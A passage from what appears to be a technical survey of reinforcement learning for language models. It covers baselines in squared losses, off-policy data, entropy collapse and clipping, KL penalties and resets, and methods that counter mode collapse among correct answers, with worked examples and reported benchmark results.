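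$$\Big(\log \hat Z(x)+\log\rho(y)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad \log\hat Z(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j}\Big(\frac{r_j}{\beta}-\log\rho(y_j)\Big).$$

At the optimum, every term in the average equals $\log Z(x)$, so any set of responses gives the right constant. This average differs from the leave-one-out estimate only by including each response's own term, which multiplies every error by $(M-1)/M$ and leaves the direction of the update unchanged.

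### Two responses in numbers

In this example, $\beta=0.1$ and the reference solves the prompt 1% of the time, so the exact starting value is $0.1\log(0.99+0.01e^{10})\approx 0.54$. The policy has written a correct response with reward 1 and log-ratio 2, and a wrong one with reward 0 and log-ratio −1. The methods all compute $\beta\log\rho+b-r$ and differ only in the baseline $b$.

| Baseline | $b$ | Error, correct response | Error, wrong response |
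|---|---|---|---|
| Exact starting value | 0.54 | −0.26 | 0.44 |
| Average over both responses (trajectory balance) | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| The other response (Advantage Matching) | 0.10 and 0.80 | −0.70 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the mean squared error is $(0.35^2+0.35^2)/2\approx 0.12$. Reducing it raises the probability of the correct response and lowers that of the wrong one. The error is zero when their log-ratios differ by $1/\beta=10$, as they do at the exact optimum, where they are 4.6 and −5.4. The update reverses if the gap grows beyond 10, whereas GRPO without a KL penalty has no such stopping point.

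The loss also acts on responses with equal rewards. Suppose both responses are correct, with log-ratios of 4 and 0. The errors in the second row become 0.2 and −0.2, so the update lowers the first response's probability and raises the second's until the odds between them match those under the reference. GRPO's reward advantages are zero for both.

The strength of these effects depends on $\beta$. Do and colleagues train with $\beta=0.001$ and give a reward of 2/3 for a correct answer, plus 1/3 for the right format. For two well-formatted responses, one right and one wrong, the error would disappear only if their log-ratios differed by 667 nats. A difference of 50 nats changes the error by only 0.05, so the reward accounts for nearly all of the error in these runs.

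The table gives their average single-sample accuracy over six mathematics and five programming benchmarks. The hybrid version adds written solutions from a fixed dataset.

| Model and task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Advantage Matching | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 20.6% | 21.7% | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 38.8% | 38.7% | 40.6% | 40.0% |
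| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 40.2% | 41.2% | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, programming | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, programming | 72.8% | 72.4% | 73.7% | 73.3% |

Advantage Matching scores 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than GRPO. Because $\beta$ is small, the gain probably comes more from other differences, such as how the method weights whole responses, than from matching the target. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Advantage Matching beat Dr. GRPO by 2.0 points with one sample and tied with it with eight.

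### Learning from text the policy did not write

In theory, the squared losses can use responses from any policy. Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the KL-regularised optimum with such data, provided that the network can represent the optimum. The data must also cover the relevant responses, because the loss cannot correct the probabilities of responses that are missing from the data.

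The choice of baseline determines what a policy can learn from a dataset. If the dataset contains only correct solutions, the untrained policy already has zero error under trajectory balance, because every log-ratio is zero and every reward is the same. TBRM can remove the error by changing only its stored value. SPO can learn from correct solutions alone because it uses 800 samples per prompt to fix its starting value in advance, so a correct response keeps a nonzero error until its probability has risen by the required factor.

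Cohen and colleagues built such a dataset from correct programs written by people, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the reference model, and earlier SPO and PPO runs, and drew half of each batch from it. Training remained stable. Compared with SPO without these programs, pass@10 improved and accuracy with one attempt rose from 6.0% to 6.3%, with half as much sampling during training. PPO did not receive the same programs, so the comparison with PPO does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra programs.

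A further experiment suggests that estimates at individual tokens can improve results. In shorter runs, replacing a quarter of the training data with 50,000 responses that carried sampled success rates at the tokens where those rates changed most improved performance significantly. Training on the sampled continuations as ordinary responses instead matched the baseline. The theorem that the final error suffices describes the optimum, so better token-level targets may still help training reach it faster.

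DQO depended on importance weights to use its fixed dataset. It multiplies each loss by the ratio of the current policy's probability for the response to the starting model's, capped at $e\approx 2.72$. When Ji and colleagues removed the weight from the policy loss, GSM8K accuracy fell from 64.5% to 58.7% or less. At the exact optimum, every token residual is zero, so the weights would make no difference. Before training reaches the optimum, a value network trained on unweighted old data learns an average over the wrong distribution of tokens.

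Advantage Matching also uses importance weights, even for its slightly outdated samples. Do and colleagues train a version that applies one weight to each whole response and uses the average reward as its baseline. If the weights are exact, a baseline shared by all responses to a prompt affects only the noise in the gradient, not its average. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their version averaged 43.2%, compared with 41.4% for one with no baseline. With the weights, the loss again estimates the current policy's gradient, so the method needs samples from a similar policy, as PPO does.

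For human-written solutions, they use another loss, which assumes the optimal policy would write the given solution with probability close to one. This amounts to imitation and conflicts with a target that spreads probability over all correct solutions. Adding this loss raised the average by 2.1 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and changed the other four averages by between −0.6 and 0.5 points. They suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own solutions resemble the dataset more closely. They did not give GRPO the same solutions, for example through supervised fine-tuning. In the same study, TBRM trained offline averaged 39.1%, 1.9 points below its online version.

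Speed is the practical benefit with the clearest support. In Bartoldson and colleagues' system, most processors (15 of 16, for example) generate responses for a shared store while one trains on them without waiting. The trainer alternates between recent responses and a selection based on reward, because concentrating on high rewards alone can reduce diversity. They report training at least four times as fast, with comparable or better results, on grade-school mathematics, summarisation and the search for prompts that elicit harmful output. For mathematics, the PPO results in this comparison came from another paper that used comparable hardware. Shah and colleagues' asynchronous policy-gradient runs were also stable with $k_1$ in the reward, so outdated samples do not always require a squared loss.

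## Exploration during training: why entropy falls and what the KL term does about it

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses only responses that the current policy samples, so a correct solution that the policy never writes earns no reward. GRPO also needs the responses to one prompt to differ in reward, since otherwise their advantages are all zero. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter model to write database queries. The model produced an average of 3.4 different queries in 16 attempts at a question. Typically, only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups of responses they sampled per training step contained any difference in reward.

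Reward training tends to reduce this variety further. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models for 2,400 gradient steps without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Token entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then declined towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps.

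### Why likely tokens with high advantage lower entropy

The derivative of entropy with respect to each logit, given in the section on the entropy bonus, shows what any small update does to the entropy at one prefix. If the update changes the logit of token $w$ by $\Delta z_w$, then to first order

$$\Delta H\approx\sum_w\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_w}\Delta z_w=-\mathrm{Cov}_{w\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(w),\,\Delta z_w\big).$$

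Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones. Under the policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$, the logit of $w$ changes by $\eta\,\pi(w)A(w)$, where $A(w)$ is the token's advantage. As *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out step by step, substituting this gives the formula of Cui and colleagues:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{w\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(w),\,\pi(w)A(w)\big).$$

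The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its weights. Its formula is the same, except that the advantage is not multiplied by $\pi(w)$.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only one of them leads to a reward of 1. The starting entropy is 0.898 nats.

| Correct token | Advantages of the three tokens | Entropy change, policy gradient | Entropy change, natural gradient |
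|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.6 token | 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 | −0.081η | −0.232η |
| The 0.3 token | −0.3, 0.7, −0.3 | +0.057η | +0.092η |
| The 0.1 token | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | +0.024η | +0.140η |

If the model is well calibrated, each token is correct about as often as its probability suggests. Averaging the policy-gradient column with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then gives an entropy change of −0.029η, so a well-calibrated model loses entropy on average. Cui and colleagues explain the steep early fall this way. The factor $\pi(w)$ also limits how much entropy recovers. When the rare token is correct, its logit rises by only 0.09η, compared with 0.24η for the likely token when it is correct.

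Chen and colleagues derived how updating a single sampled token changes entropy. Reinforcing a token usually lowers entropy if its surprisal is below the entropy at that prefix, and raises entropy if its surprisal is above it. These effects reverse for a token with negative advantage, so penalising an unlikely token sharpens the distribution. They confirmed all four effects in training runs that singled out tokens with probabilities above 0.7 or below 0.3.

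The formula treats the logits at each prefix as separate parameters, but a neural network shares its weights across all prefixes. To check whether the formula still describes real training, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without clipping and treated each response as one action. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's preferred answers are more often right. Because they divided each response's log-probability by its length, only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their sizes.

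### A curve relating entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that validation accuracy $R$ and average token entropy $H$ followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

in all of these runs, with two fitted constants per model and task. At zero entropy the curve reaches its maximum, $b-a$. The accuracy still to be gained from entropy $H$ is $a(e^H-1)$, which is close to $aH$ when $H$ is small, so a policy with 0.05 nats left has little room to improve.

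The experiments covered mathematics and programming tasks, using models from four families with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the Qwen2.5 models, fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The fitted constants were the same for GRPO and two other algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, but they changed smoothly with model size. Cui and colleagues warn that the curve may not be universal, because researchers using other models or off-policy data had found different entropy patterns.

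A close fit also does not show that spending entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the sequence entropy by whether the response is correct:

$$H(\pi)=h(\rho)+\rho\,H^{+}+(1-\rho)\,H^{-}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the chance of a correct response, $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the entropies among correct and among wrong responses, and $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, at most 0.693 nats. In the reported runs, $H^{-}$ was usually several times $H^{+}$. If $H^{-}$ is 60 nats and $H^{+}$ is 20, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% lowers the total entropy from 52.5 to 28.5 nats, even though neither group has become less varied. Part of the fall in entropy may therefore occur only because wrong responses, which vary more than correct ones, become less common.

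Later results only partly support the idea that a policy stops improving once its entropy runs out. Kakkar and colleagues trained two models, and the smaller one, which started with more entropy (0.40 nats against 0.17), gained more accuracy (3.33 points against 1.95). This fits the idea, but the larger model also started with higher accuracy (71.7% against 65.1%), so it had less room to improve. Cheng and colleagues' method, described earlier, ended with half the entropy of plain GRPO but higher accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes low-entropy runs that were still improving and one run whose entropy stayed high while its accuracy fluctuated. It recommends reading entropy together with validation scores. Cui and colleagues also saw no relationship between the level of entropy and accuracy once they began to control entropy.

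*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse were also more severely miscalibrated. The early fall in entropy was harmless partly because the policy's confidence was accurate, so it could rely on its confident answers. Miscalibration removes that condition.

### How clipping holds back rare tokens

The usual 20% clipping limit in PPO and GRPO is relative to a token's probability at sampling time, so it constrains rare tokens far more than common ones. In an example from *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system for reasoning models, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. In the paper's training runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

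DAPO raises the upper limit on a token's new probability from 1.2 to 1.28 times its old probability. A token that gained the maximum in every round would then go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 rounds instead of 22. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.8 times the old probability because reducing it would let updates push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero and shrink the set of responses the policy can sample.

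The wider limit kept entropy from collapsing but accounts for a small part of DAPO's result. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-32B as the developers added one technique after another.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + wider upper clip | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token in the loss | 42% |
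| + replacing prompts whose responses all succeed or all fail | 50% |

Each technique's measured gain might have been different if the techniques had been added in another order. The last one produced the largest gain, and it directly addresses a consequence of low variety by filling each batch with prompts that still produce both right and wrong answers.

Raising the limit for all tokens also lets already dominant tokens grow further. For a token with probability 0.8, the ceiling moves from 0.96 to above 1. Chen and colleagues therefore make the limit depend on the token's probability, so that it is looser for rare tokens and tighter for common ones. Doing this for the upper limit steadily raised entropy, while doing it for the lower limit steadily reduced entropy because rare tokens with negative advantage then lost more probability. They could make entropy rise first and fall later by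 switching between the two during training.

### Restraining a few tokens

The covariance formula suggests a more selective control. Cui and colleagues score each sampled token by multiplying the deviations of its log-probability and its advantage from their batch averages. The average score estimates the covariance. On the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 0.003 across all tokens but 3.1 among the top 0.2%. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) found a similar concentration over 50 steps of GRPO on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model.

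Their first method, Clip-Cov, randomly picks 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those with scores between 1 and 5 and blocks their gradients. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring 0.2% of tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.02% on a 32-billion-parameter one, and penalises movement away from the policy that generated the samples. Like the KL term in the PPO paper, this penalty limits the size of each step but does not keep the model close to its starting point.

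| Accuracy (%) | 7B, seven benchmarks | 32B, seven benchmarks | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with wider upper clip | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

The averages are the paper's own. Plain means of the seven listed scores differ by up to 1.3 points and would put Clip-Cov ahead on the smaller model, but both methods beat GRPO either way. When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. The wider clip also raised entropy and achieved most of the same gain on AIME 2024, but its runs later became unstable and lost accuracy.

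Changing so few updates can alter the whole entropy curve, which is good evidence for the covariance account. Clip-Cov is less certain as a remedy. *What Broke & Why* recommends it but reports that it slows some collapses without preventing them. One run took an early lead in evaluation scores, but its response length later collapsed.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

A KL penalty towards the reference also affects entropy. Under the natural policy gradient, subtracting $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward changes the formula to

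$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\,A\big)+\eta\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\log\pi,\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big).$$

The second term is zero at the start of training, when the two policies agree. It becomes positive as the policy gives its likely tokens more probability than the reference does, and then counteracts further sharpening. An entropy bonus would instead add $\eta\alpha$ times the variance of $\log\pi$, which pushes entropy up from the first step.

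DAPO omits the KL term. Its developers argue that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so a restriction that suits preference training is unnecessary. The size of the penalty supports this argument. If a policy differs from the reference by 0.1 nats per token, the difference adds up to 1,000 nats over 10,000 tokens. At $\beta=0.001$, the summed penalty is then 1, which equals the full reward for a correct answer when rewards are zero or one. However, the developers' table has no row for the KL term, so it does not show whether removing the term helped. Cui and colleagues tested a reference penalty and found that it held entropy steady but lowered accuracy.

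Another objection concerns critical tokens, the few choices that decide whether a solution succeeds. If the reference gives the right choice a probability of 0.001, raising it to 0.9 adds about 5.9 nats to the KL divergence. At $\beta=0.1$, the resulting penalty is a serious obstacle because it cancels 0.59 of the reward, but at $\beta=0.001$ it is trivial. With the small coefficients common in reasoning work, the accumulated penalty from many modest changes is therefore a larger problem than the penalty from any single change.

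One way to keep the penalty without this growing cost is to replace the reference from time to time with the current policy. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *R3*, credit this approach to ProRL, a method for prolonged training that combined KL control with reference resets and uncovered reasoning behaviours the base model lacked. Each reset returns the penalty to zero. If training reached the KL-only optimum before every reset, the policy after $n$ rounds would be

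$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the original reference. This is the optimum for a coefficient of $\beta/n$. In the earlier three-answer example with $\beta=0.5$, the wrong answer would have a probability of 16.9% after one round and 2.7% after two, while the two right answers stayed in their original ratio of 3 to 1. Resets thus allow a large total change in small stages. They cannot restore variety that training has already lost, because the new reference has lost it too.

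Kakkar and colleagues directly compared a temporary KL penalty with no penalty, and the temporary penalty worked better. They trained Gemma 4 E4B, the smaller of their two models, with $\beta=0.005$ for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 nats, and the model was still improving after step 100. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and fell to 0.10 nats, and accuracy stalled. The schedule improved accuracy by 2.09 points with a single deterministic answer and by 1.96 points with a majority vote. Their recipe already included DAPO's wider upper clip, which evidently did not prevent the collapse.

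### How capable the reference already is

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer an explanation for these conflicting results. They reduced planning to finding a path through a graph from a given start node to a given target. Each token is a node, and a response is correct if its tokens form a valid path between the two. They first trained a one-layer transformer on random walks through a 100-node graph. Their proofs assume that the model's next-token probabilities depend only on the current node and the target.

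Without a KL penalty, the probability of invalid steps provably goes to zero on the training problems. Once only valid steps remain, further training cannot reduce the policy's expected distance from a uniform choice among them, and in practice increases it. In the experiment, training accuracy reached 100%, but the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path for each pair of nodes. Continued training then lowered accuracy on pairs outside the training set.

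With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the probability of each next step $k$ settles either at zero or in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)\,\exp\!\big(p(k)/\lambda\big),$$

where $p(k)$ is the chance that the current policy completes a valid path after that step. The exponent contains an ordinary success probability, not a soft value, because their loss penalises each token separately.

Since $p(k)$ is at most 1, training can multiply the odds of a good step against a bad one by at most $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 148 at $\lambda=0.2$. Suppose only one step is valid and the policy always succeeds after it. If the reference gives that step a probability of 0.3, training can raise it to 98.5%. If the reference gives it 0.001, the limit is 12.9%. With a capable reference, the policy therefore loses little accuracy to the penalty and keeps the reference's range of valid steps, while a weak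 reference limits how much the policy can learn. The coefficient also has a large effect, since halving $\lambda$ would raise the 12.9% limit to 95.7%.

This fits the larger experiments reasonably well. Gemma 4 E4B was already instruction-tuned and solved 65% of its database questions before training, and a small penalty helped it. DAPO started from a base model that solved almost none of the AIME problems. Cui and colleagues, who found that the penalty hurt, also trained base models. But the runs also differed in their tasks and coefficients, and capability alone does not explain the results. The instruction-tuned model that Shah and colleagues trained to predict program inputs and outputs did best with no KL term, though it was compared with a penalty of $\beta=0.1$, twenty times the highest value in the database runs. Starting with a small penalty and later removing it seems a sensible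 default, since the reference is most useful as a guide before the policy has surpassed it.

Wang and colleagues also found that Q-learning could serve as an alternative to the KL penalty. When it rewarded reaching the target and penalised each invalid step, it matched the policy gradient's training accuracy, did significantly better on unseen pairs and kept many correct paths. When it rewarded only the finished path, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Many language tasks have no way to check individual steps, which limits how widely this result applies.

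### Collapse as accumulated sampling noise

The covariance formula describes the average update over every possible token. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to noise from training on a limited number of samples. They start from an ideal step, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy. This step multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. The proportions among correct responses, which they call the target distribution of reinforcement learning, should therefore never change, but in practice these responses become less varied.

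In the simplest case Huang and colleagues consider, a model samples its own responses and trains on all of them with a reward of 1. The expected change in its weights is zero, but each sample still changes the policy. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and the learning rate on the logits is 0.5. Whichever token the model samples rises to a probability of 0.62, and entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.663 nats. The next sample comes from the changed policy, and nothing restores the original probabilities, so the deviations accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls at every such step, provided that entropy is a concave function of the weights along all the possible updates.

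The covariance formula gives zero change in this example because both tokens have zero advantage. The loss comes from the next order of approximation and is about $\eta^2/8$ per step. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps would halve the effect of noise but leave the covariance effect unchanged. Averaging each update over more samples would also reduce the effect of noise. The same mechanism causes the loss of paths in Wang and colleagues' theorem. There, every correct path earns 1 with no baseline, so once errors have disappeared, the updates are only noise. GRPO makes no update when a whole group is correct, but its updates on mixed groups remain noisy. In an ablation by Huang and colleagues, methods that subtract a baseline from the reward slowed the fall in entropy while reaching similar training rewards.

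They also reversed the sign, giving every response a reward of −1. Likely responses then receive most of the penalties, so entropy should rise if training simply reinforces whatever is common. The noise account predicts that entropy will fall on average, through rare but large drops, and such drops did appear.

For two tokens with separate logits, the theorem's concavity condition holds only while neither token has more than about 82% of the probability. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same noise raises expected entropy slightly. Late in training, most next-token distributions are more confident than that, so the proof does not establish that noise drives the final stage of collapse.

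Correct responses would become less varied even without sampling noise. Suppose the tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 are both correct and the 0.6 token is wrong. An exact policy-gradient step raises their logits by 0.18η and 0.06η, which widens the gap between them. A natural-gradient step raises both by 0.6η, which preserves the ratio of their probabilities. Unlike ordinary training, the ideal step of Huang and colleagues also preserves this ratio.

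Their proposed remedy, conditional KL regularisation, penalises only changes in the proportions among correct responses. For each correct response in a group, it takes the log-ratio of policy to reference and subtracts the average log-ratio of all the correct responses. It does not penalise wrong responses. If a group has two correct responses and both have become likelier by 4 nats, the ordinary penalty applies to both, but the conditional penalty is zero. If one has risen by 4 nats and the other has not changed, the conditional penalty lowers the first response's reward by $2\beta$ and raises the second's by $2\beta$.

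Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH for 20 epochs. A conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the distribution over correct responses about as well as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. Models trained with no penalty did better on problems similar to the training set, but their pass@k collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 problems. On those problems, the conditional penalty did better than an ordinary one of similar strength.

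## Diversity of the trained model: what the optimum prescribes and what is measured

Entropy falls during training, but a finished model may still be as varied as its target distribution, the distribution over responses that maximises its objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this target often puts most of its probability on a single kind of response. If so, even perfect optimisation would often lead to mode collapse, where a model's output concentrates on one or a few of the good responses it could give.

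### Two responses under the optimum

With the KL penalty alone, the earlier formula for the log-ratio of two responses under the optimum becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta=0.001$, a common setting, the optimal policy favors the higher-reward response by $e^{100}$ to 1, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$ to 1. A reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, so at this coefficient the target is in effect the top-scoring response, even if it scored highest by accident.

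When the rewards are equal, the ratio stays at the reference's value for every $\beta$, as in the earlier example with three answers. When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ decides which response is likelier. In one simulated problem, GX-Chen and colleagues used a response with reward 0.75 and reference log-probability −4.05, and another with reward 1 and log-probability −5.95. The two are equally likely at

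$$\beta=\frac{1-0.75}{-4.05+5.95}\approx 0.132.$$

The better response is 0.79 times as likely as the other at $\beta=0.15$, 1.8 times as likely at 0.10, and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01.

The forward-KL optimum, which a $k_3$ loss approaches, is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda^*-r(y))$, so its ratio is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\cdot\frac{\lambda^*-r(y_2)}{\lambda^*-r(y_1)}.$$

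At the forward-KL optimum, equal rewards again leave the reference's ratio unchanged, but unequal rewards have a much milder effect. If the two responses with a reward gap of 0.1 were the only ones possible, their odds at $\beta=0.001$ would be about 200 to 1 instead of $e^{100}$ to 1. The optimum can also give probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference, provided its reward is higher than that of every response the reference can produce.

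GX-Chen and colleagues show that the effect of the divergence's direction, which is often blamed for collapse, depends on how flexible the model is. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL placed the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL spread it over both. When they could adjust the probability of each outcome separately, minimising either divergence recovered both peaks. They regard large language models as closer to the flexible case, where the target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

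### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues write in the conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective "by construction induces diversity collapse" under weak regularisation and equal verifiable rewards. They call a target distribution diverse only if every high-reward response has high probability. If the reference model favours one of two correct answers by 15 to 1, a target that keeps those odds fails this test, although the rarer answer still makes up 6% of correct responses.

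Juneja and colleagues, by contrast, use a very weak criterion for avoiding collapse. They prove that if the reference gives every action nonzero probability, the regularised optimum does too, and they conclude that the model cannot collapse. But a probability of $e^{-100}$ would satisfy their theorem, so the theorem offers little practical assurance against collapse.

The title's claim is fair for unequal rewards and a small $\beta$. For equal rewards, keeping the original model's ratio of probabilities is not collapse, and the experiment GX-Chen and colleagues use to illustrate their theory does not fit that theory well. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the runs without their correction ended up giving a single answer. In most of these it was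 "1", which they say was more likely under the original model.

They do not report how much likelier it was, and the prediction depends on that number. Every well-formed response earns the same reward, so the optimum should keep the original model's ratio of well-formed "1" answers to well-formed "2" answers. The optimum would contain one "2" in a thousand answers only if the original model preferred "1" by about a thousand to one. Any run that settled on "2" also departed from the optimum, which never reverses the order of two equally rewarded answers. Each $\beta$ has only one optimum, so differences between seeds must come from the optimisation.

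The objective does very little to prevent this. If the original model gave the two numbers equally often, dropping one of them would lower the objective by $\beta\log 2$, which is 0.0007 at $\beta=0.001$ and 0.02 at $\beta=0.03$, compared with a reward of 1. The target policy is varied, but a collapsed policy scores almost as well, so the objective only weakly counteracts the sampling noise described in the last section.

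As the last section showed, even exact policy-gradient steps widen the gap between two right answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the odds of any two outcomes change under such steps:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where $p$ is an outcome's probability and $a$ its advantage.

Their theorem covers expected reward alone, so it does not support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty one adds. With a KL penalty, every outcome has the same regularised reward at the optimum, so all the advantages are zero and the drift stops. The drift is also slow once errors are rare. For example, if there are two right answers at odds of 1.5 to 1 and a single wrong answer, following the exact gradient while the error rate falls from 10% to 1% raises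 the odds only to about 2.3 to 1.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, also trace collapse to the optimisation and not to the correct-or-incorrect reward, which is indifferent between right answers. Their mathematical model leaves out KL and entropy terms. It explains why a lost answer seldom comes back: a solution with probability 0.001 appears in at most 1.6% of groups of 16 responses, and the expected size of the update to its logit shrinks in proportion to its probability.

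### Methods that change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts rewards so that all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. Among the sampled responses whose reward reaches a threshold, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor $z$. Every response $y$ above the threshold then receives

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

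and the rest keep their original rewards. The added term cancels the reference's preference among the good responses.

In the earlier example with three answers and $\beta=0.5$, the rare right answer's reward would rise from 1 to 1.55, and the optimum would change from (0.169, 0.623, 0.208) to (0.119, 0.440, 0.440). The adjustment is tiny at the small coefficients common in practice. At $\beta=0.001$, a response that is $e^{50}$ times less likely than the anchor gains only 0.05 in reward.

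Substituting the adjusted reward into the objective gives $r(z)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\beta\log\pi(y)$ for a good response. MARA therefore replaces the KL penalty on good responses with an entropy bonus of the same weight. It also has the same weakness as that bonus, since its exact target gives every string above the threshold the same probability, including badly written ones that end in the right answer. Training on samples from a competent model may never come close to that target. In many MARA runs on the one-or-two task, the model learned the format and still produced the two numbers almost equally often.

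Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome and treats that probability as a constant in the gradient. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p}\Big[\frac{r(o)}{p(o)}\nabla\log p(o)\Big]=\sum_o r(o)\,\nabla\log p(o),$$

which no longer favours outcomes for being common. The sum is the gradient of a reward-weighted log-likelihood, which is highest when $p(o)$ is proportional to $r(o)$. The method thus amounts to minimising a forward KL towards a reward-proportional target.

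The version for GRPO estimates $p(o)$ as the outcome's share of the group. Suppose six of eight responses answer "1", two answer "2", and all are correct. The scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4, with a mean of 2, so the advantages before normalisation are −0.67 for "1" and 2 for "2". Ordinary GRPO would make no update. An outcome missing from the group still gets no credit, so the method cannot recover answers the policy has stopped sampling. It also needs a rule for when two responses count as the same outcome.

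Sinha and colleagues tested inverse scaling on a grid with several equally good end points, where they could compute the target exactly. GRPO concentrated on one of them even with an entropy bonus. In two dimensions, inverse scaling reduced the distance from the target from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

FlowRL (2025) trains the policy towards a target distribution proportional to the exponential of the reward. Like the trajectory-balance loss in an earlier section, it draws on generative flow networks and learns the normalising constant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL minimises the reverse KL to that target, and so can settle on whichever good response it finds first. On the grid, FlowRL did collapse onto one end point and scored the same as GRPO. But a flexible policy that minimised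 either the forward or the reverse KL would match the whole target, so the objection applies to the training process rather than the optimum.

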